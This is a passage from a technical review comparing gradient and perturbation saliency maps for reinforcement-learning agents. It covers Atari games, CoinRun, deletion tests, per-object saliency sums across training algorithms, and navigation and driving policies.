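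For these agents, a map that lit up over one tunnel and stayed dark over its mirror image could be faithful. The error would be in assuming that the agent treats everything people call a "tunnel" the same way. Atrey and colleagues used another training algorithm, so we can't assume that their agent behaved like this. They measured saliency on the moved tunnel but did not report where the ball went, so we can't tell whether the agent ignored the tunnel or still aimed at it, in which case the dark map was wrong.

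Their criticism of the reading holds in both cases, because a bright tunnel in one frame does not show that an agent aims at tunnels in general. They also acknowledge that an agent may divide up the game differently from a person. But readers could easily mistake their conclusion that saliency maps "cannot be trusted to reflect causal relationships" between concepts and behaviour for a finding that the maps misdescribe the network. The Breakout case can't support that finding.

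Breakout starts with the same wall every time, which may be why agents don't learn a general idea of a tunnel. *Understanding RL Vision* proposes that networks tend to develop features people can interpret only when their training is varied enough, though it calls this hypothesis highly unproven.

### Later tests on Pong and other games

In 2025, *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* still described readings of saliency maps as rarely tested by experiment. Some researchers have changed the game to test them, however, and their clearest result comes from Pong.

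The opponent in Pong is programmed to follow the ball, so its paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained ordinary agents that scored well and had sensible-looking saliency maps. When they hid the opponent but let it keep playing, the agents failed even to catch the ball.

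The maps had marked the ball and both paddles. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) say in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* that this misleads viewers into thinking the agent attends to everything relevant. The map correctly marked the opponent's paddle, but it could not show that the agent was using the paddle to estimate the ball's height. Removing the opponent from view also makes the game look unfamiliar, so the agent's failure alone might only show confusion. Another version of the game partly addresses this by keeping the opponent visible but freezing it while the ball travels towards the agent, and performance dropped there too.

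These versions belong to a collection that began with *HackAtari* (2024), which had 50 variations on 16 games. By 2025 the collection had grown to more than 224 variations on over 33 games. The games' original code is not public, so the researchers change them by overwriting the console's memory as the game runs.

An agent might do badly in an altered game only because the game has become harder. To rule this out, Blüml and colleagues chose changes that should make games easier, such as stopping all the cars in Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a road. They tested people and agents on 15 games with one change each. People improved on 13 of them, while the agents' scores mostly fell. Even IMPALA, the best of the agents without built-in object recognition, lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15.

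Blüml and colleagues say that altering the environment is the only way to expose shortcuts explicitly. *Understanding RL Vision* shows that editing the network can also test an interpretation of a saliency map. Its agent plays CoinRun, a game of running and jumping through randomly generated levels. Its maps trace the value estimate back to a hidden layer that detects objects. The maps suggested which feature detected buzzsaws, a deadly obstacle, so the researchers edited the network's weights by hand to remove that feature. Over 10,000 levels, failures caused by buzzsaws rose from 0.37 to 12.76 per cent, while failures caused by enemies hardly changed.

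That supports the reading. In a second test, the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible in the game and left the network alone, and buzzsaws caused failure in 32.20 per cent of levels. Removing the feature had produced only about two-fifths of this effect, so the researchers inferred that the agent had other ways of detecting buzzsaws.

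## Gradient and perturbation maps compared on the same agents

Few researchers have measured both gradient maps and perturbation maps of the same agent. Atrey and colleagues did so for Amidar, where neither kind tracked the agent's behaviour well. *Evaluating Saliency Map Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Helmboldt, 2022), a master's thesis, compares more methods on a single game, Breakout. It leaves out the local blur method but compares the raw gradient with two other perturbation methods, LIME and RISE.

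### Blacking out pixels while the agent plays

Helmboldt used a deletion test, which hides the pixels that a map ranks highest and measures the damage. It works in the opposite direction to Huber and colleagues' insertion test, and it tracks the game score instead of the network's output. At every time step, the procedure is:

1. Make a saliency map of the unaltered stack of four frames.
2. Paint a fixed share of the pixels black, starting with those the map ranks highest.
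3. Let the agent choose its move from the altered stack.

The agent played one episode for each share of pixels, from 0 to 10 per cent. With a better map, a smaller share should be enough to ruin the agent's play.

Helmboldt trained two Q-networks. One scored 38 points and the other 380, because only the second one's training treated a lost life as the end of a game. He counted play as ruined once the score fell to 5 per cent of its usual level. With every brick worth one point, the stronger agent usually earned 100, so its threshold was 5, and random play scored 5 or less in 99 per cent of 1,000 episodes. These are the smallest shares that ruined play:

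| Method | Weaker agent | Stronger agent |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| RISE | 1.2% | 1.4% |
| Raw gradient | 1.4% | 1.5% |
| Grad-CAM times raw gradient | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| LIME, Quickshift segmentation | Not reached | 1.4% |
| LIME, Felzenszwalb segmentation | 2.0% | 4.6% |
| Grad-CAM | Not reached | 2.7% |
| SmoothGrad | Not reached | Not reached |

Relevance propagation clearly performed best. On an 84 by 84 frame, it needed only about 35 pixels to ruin the stronger agent's play, while the raw gradient needed about 106. The raw gradient performed about as well as RISE and better than both methods that use Grad-CAM. Helmboldt remarks that multiplying the raw gradient by Grad-CAM made the maps look nicer, with fewer stray pixels, but less accurate at ranking pixels.

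SmoothGrad, which was designed to reduce noise in gradient maps, came last. Even at SmoothGrad's most damaging setting, the stronger agent kept 13 per cent of its score. The maps mostly marked the empty area below the bricks, where blacking out pixels has no effect because they are already black. Helmboldt suspects that the added noise put bright specks in this area and that the gradient responded to them. If so, the maps may have been accurate, because a bright speck there looks like a ball and an agent could easily react to it. The test could not detect this because it only darkens pixels.

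The perturbation methods took about 30 times as long as the gradient methods. For each map, RISE ran the network on 8,000 altered inputs and SmoothGrad on 50, while the raw gradient required one run.

### Weaknesses of the ranking

The results are noisy because each share of missing pixels was tested with only one episode. The weaker agent sometimes scored twice its usual total with pixels missing. Helmboldt used the first point at which a curve touched the threshold, which favours methods with erratic curves. For example, Grad-CAM times the raw gradient reached the weaker agent's threshold on a brief dip, and most later points were above it. The gap of 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points between RISE and the raw gradient is therefore too small to be meaningful. The weaker agent's threshold was also at most about two points, so a couple of lucky bounces could decide whether it counted as ruined.

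The thesis has no random maps for comparison, which makes some results hard to interpret. LIME with Quickshift removed a horizontal strip from the middle of the wall and left the ball and paddle visible, yet the stronger agent could barely play. Helmboldt concludes that the agents use these bricks as reference points. That may be true, but the unfamiliar picture could also have confused the agent. Removing random strips would have helped separate these explanations.

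Retraining the network on images with the marked pixels removed can reduce the problem, because images with gaps are then part of its training data. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* notes that several saliency methods did little better than random rankings in a benchmark that used this kind of retraining.

Relevance propagation scored highest largely by deleting the ball. Any player needs to see the ball, so a hand-written ball detector would probably have scored about as well without using the network. The test also favors maps with fine detail, and RISE can hardly separate a ball from its surroundings because it builds its masks from a coarse grid with cells about nine pixels wide.

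This difference in resolution may also explain why the two families marked different things. Helmboldt reports that the gradient methods mostly marked the ball, the paddle and the lower bricks, while the perturbation methods marked the upper right bricks. Removing either set of pixels harmed the agents, so he recommends using one method from each family. That seems sensible, although his results can't show whether the families detect different kinds of dependence or only differ in how precisely they can locate it.

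### Adding up the saliency on each object

Beylier, Selder and colleagues avoided judging individual pixels in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They labelled the objects in a fixed set of 50 inputs per game and added up the saliency on each object:

h(o) = (1/N) Σₓ Σₚ Sₚ(x)

Here N is the number of inputs, x is one of them, p runs over the pixels of object o, and Sₚ(x) is the saliency of pixel p. Dividing an object's total by the total for all labelled objects gives its share. For example, a ball of two pixels with a saliency of 3 each has a total of 6, and a wall of 100 pixels with a saliency of 0.1 each has a total of 10. If these are the only labelled objects, the wall's share is 62.5 per cent, although each of its pixels looks dim on the map.

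Ten agents were trained with each of four algorithms on Breakout, Pong, Space Invaders and Ms Pac-Man. A2C and PPO produce actor-critic agents, DQN produces an ordinary Q-network, and QR-DQN produces a network that predicts the distribution of returns instead of their average. The main saliency method was layer-wise relevance propagation.

In Breakout, every agent's saliency first moved from the bricks and the on-screen score to the ball and paddle, before the agent scored much better. DQN and QR-DQN agents ended with about 60 per cent of their saliency on the bricks, compared with about 20 per cent for A2C and PPO agents.

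Beylier and colleagues then tested whether this difference affected play by changing the colour of the bricks. They measured the relative change in reward, (r′ − r)/r, where r is the average reward over ten ordinary episodes and r′ the average over ten altered ones. It approached −1 for DQN and QR-DQN, meaning they lost almost all their reward, but stayed near 0 for A2C and PPO. Changing the colour of the score display and the wall above the bricks had no measurable effect on any of the algorithms.

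This is a stronger test than most interpretations of saliency maps get, because the maps predicted which agents would fail. Comparing agents on the same inputs also controls for some faults of the saliency method. If the method exaggerates the importance of bricks for every agent, that can't explain why two algorithms differ.

Four algorithms are a small sample, and they differ in many ways. Another experiment changed only the size of the replay buffer, a store of past play that Q-networks reuse during training. As the buffer grew from 100 steps to a million, the share of saliency on the bricks rose from about 25 to 60 per cent for the Q-network agents. DQN agents with small buffers also coped better with recoloured bricks. This effect was weaker for QR-DQN, and each setting had only three agents, but the experiment links saliency on the bricks to fragility within a single algorithm.

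Using relevance propagation as the main method is a possible weakness. For the Atari agents, Beylier and colleagues used a rule that keeps only positive contributions, and Sixt and colleagues showed that rules of this type lose information about the later layers. Helmboldt's rule also keeps negative contributions, so his favourable result does not apply to the rule used for the Atari agents. This makes confirmation from other saliency methods more important.

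### How far four methods agree

Beylier and colleagues repeated the main Atari measurements with raw gradients, SmoothGrad and an adapted version of the local blur method. The adapted score is

S = ½‖F(I) − F(I′)‖²,

where F is the list of 512 values in the last hidden layer, I is the original input, and I′ is the input with one spot blurred. The two gradient methods also explained this layer. The three checks therefore ignore the output layer, which turns the hidden values into a choice of action. This may matter little for blurring, since Huber and colleagues found that the original blur score barely depends on that layer's weights.

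All four methods gave the bricks a much larger share of the saliency for DQN and QR-DQN than for the other two algorithms. In both Breakout and Space Invaders, profiles differed more between algorithms than within them, whichever method produced the maps.

The methods also agreed in a custom version of Pong with two balls. In one variant, the second ball was worth nothing, and in another, the agent earned points by hitting it. All four methods assigned more saliency to the original ball in the first variant and to the second ball in the second. When the agents could reach only one of the balls, they usually went for the one with more saliency.

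The methods agreed less on the sizes of the shares. For A2C and PPO, SmoothGrad gave the bricks more weight than the other methods did, possibly because saliency from the ball or the score display had spread into the brick wall. In the custom Pong games, relevance propagation put most of its saliency on objects, while raw gradients, SmoothGrad and the blur method each put more than 60 per cent on the background.

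That result is surprising for the blur method, because blurring a plain background changes nothing. The likely reason is that the blurred spots are wide, so a small ball appears as a much larger bright patch. A person would connect the patch with the ball at once, but most of its pixels are background. The blur map may be easier to read than the gradient map but no better confined to objects.

In another task, a simulated arm had to press the right button. Relevance propagation showed significantly more saliency on the buttons in agents trained with moving buttons than in those trained with fixed ones (p = 0.009, ten agents in each group). Raw gradients showed a difference in the same direction, but it was not conclusive. Beylier and colleagues did not try the blur method on this task.

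### Why scattered maps can give similar totals

Summing saliency over each object may remove much of the gradient's scatter, but this is an inference that the paper does not test. Suppose each pixel's saliency fluctuates independently, with a standard deviation equal to its average. The total over n pixels then has a standard deviation of 1/√n times its own average. This is about 3 per cent for a wall of 1,000 pixels and 71 per cent for a ball of two pixels. Averaging over 50 independent inputs reduces the ball's figure to 10 per cent.

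Real pixels and frames aren't independent, so the improvement is probably smaller. Summing also can't correct every fault. Beylier and colleagues took absolute values before summing, so positive and negative gradients can't cancel, but the eight-pixel example needed them to cancel.

An object's total saliency also depends on its size. When Beylier and colleagues enlarged the ball in Pong, relevance propagation gave it a substantially larger share even before training. Comparing one object's share across agents is therefore safer than comparing the ball with the wall in a single agent. In these experiments, the choice between raw gradients and blurring made little difference to comparisons across agents.

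### Robots that follow written instructions

Newer policies often take a written instruction along with camera images. *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (Makowski, Gode and colleagues, 2026) compares Integrated Gradients with a perturbation method, the Interventional Significance Score (ISS), on four such policies, which guide a robot through a building by choosing to go forward, turn or stop.

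*Embodied Interpretability* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduced ISS for robot arms. Like the local blur method, ISS uses a mask to blend an image with a blurred copy, but it blurs many randomly chosen patches at once. A patch's score is the average squared change in the robot's action over all the runs that blurred it. Suppose each run blurs half of the patches, and only one patch matters, changing the action by 1. That patch scores 1, but every other patch scores 0.5, because half of the runs that blur it also blur the one that matters. Irrelevant patches therefore score above zero, so only differences between scores are informative. Blurring many patches at once also lets ISS detect redundant cues, as LIME can.

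Makowski and colleagues measured changes in the robot's predicted path and heading. At 200 decision points, they also marked by hand the parts of the image that mattered for the next move. They then calculated what fraction of each map's highest-ranked pixels fell inside the marked areas:

| Policy | ISS, top 1% | Gradients, top 1% | ISS, top 10% | Gradients, top 10% | ISS, top 50% | Gradients, top 50% |
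|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CorrectNav | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| AwareVLN | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| DualVLN | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| NaVILA | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.37 |

ISS did clearly better than Integrated Gradients at the very top of the ranking for three of the four policies. When half of the image was included, Integrated Gradients did slightly better for every policy except AwareVLN. The gradient maps also looked more diffuse, and Makowski and colleagues suggest that the gradient may fade as it propagates back through such a large network.

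The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of perturbation, because Integrated Gradients explained how probable the network considered its chosen output, whereas ISS explained where the robot would go. The experiment also included no raw gradient maps. A random map would score whatever fraction of the image the researchers had marked, and without that fraction it is hard to judge how good even 0.66 is.

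Like agreement with human gaze, agreement with hand-drawn marks is evidence that a map is readable, not that it is faithful. Makowski and colleagues infer from the middling scores that the policies are about as sensitive to irrelevant areas as to relevant ones, but this inference is valid only if the maps are faithful.

Zhang and colleagues report that ISS explains robot-arm policies more faithfully than existing methods do, and that the share of high scores falling on irrelevant background predicts how well a policy performs in new conditions. The second result would connect the maps to behaviour, as the recoloured bricks did in Breakout.

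Even a faithful map of a single decision may not reliably show which inputs a robot needs to finish its task. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026) ran deletion and insertion tests over whole task attempts, hiding or keeping blocks of input and recording how often the robot succeeded. Rankings of the blocks based on the attempt's outcome did better in both tests than rankings based on the immediate change in the action. Gradient maps and blur maps both measure an immediate change, so this limitation would apply to both.

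Measured comparisons of gradient and perturbation maps are hard to find for driving policies. Researchers have instead tested these policies by editing the scene. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined 246 scenes with a pedestrian near the car. Where the pedestrian was on the planned path, only 1.9 per cent of responses were genuine avoidance, and the median change in planned distance was at most 8 centimetres for every policy. In such a scene, a saliency map could highlight the pedestrian because of a tiny change in the plan, and a viewer could easily conclude that the car would yield.
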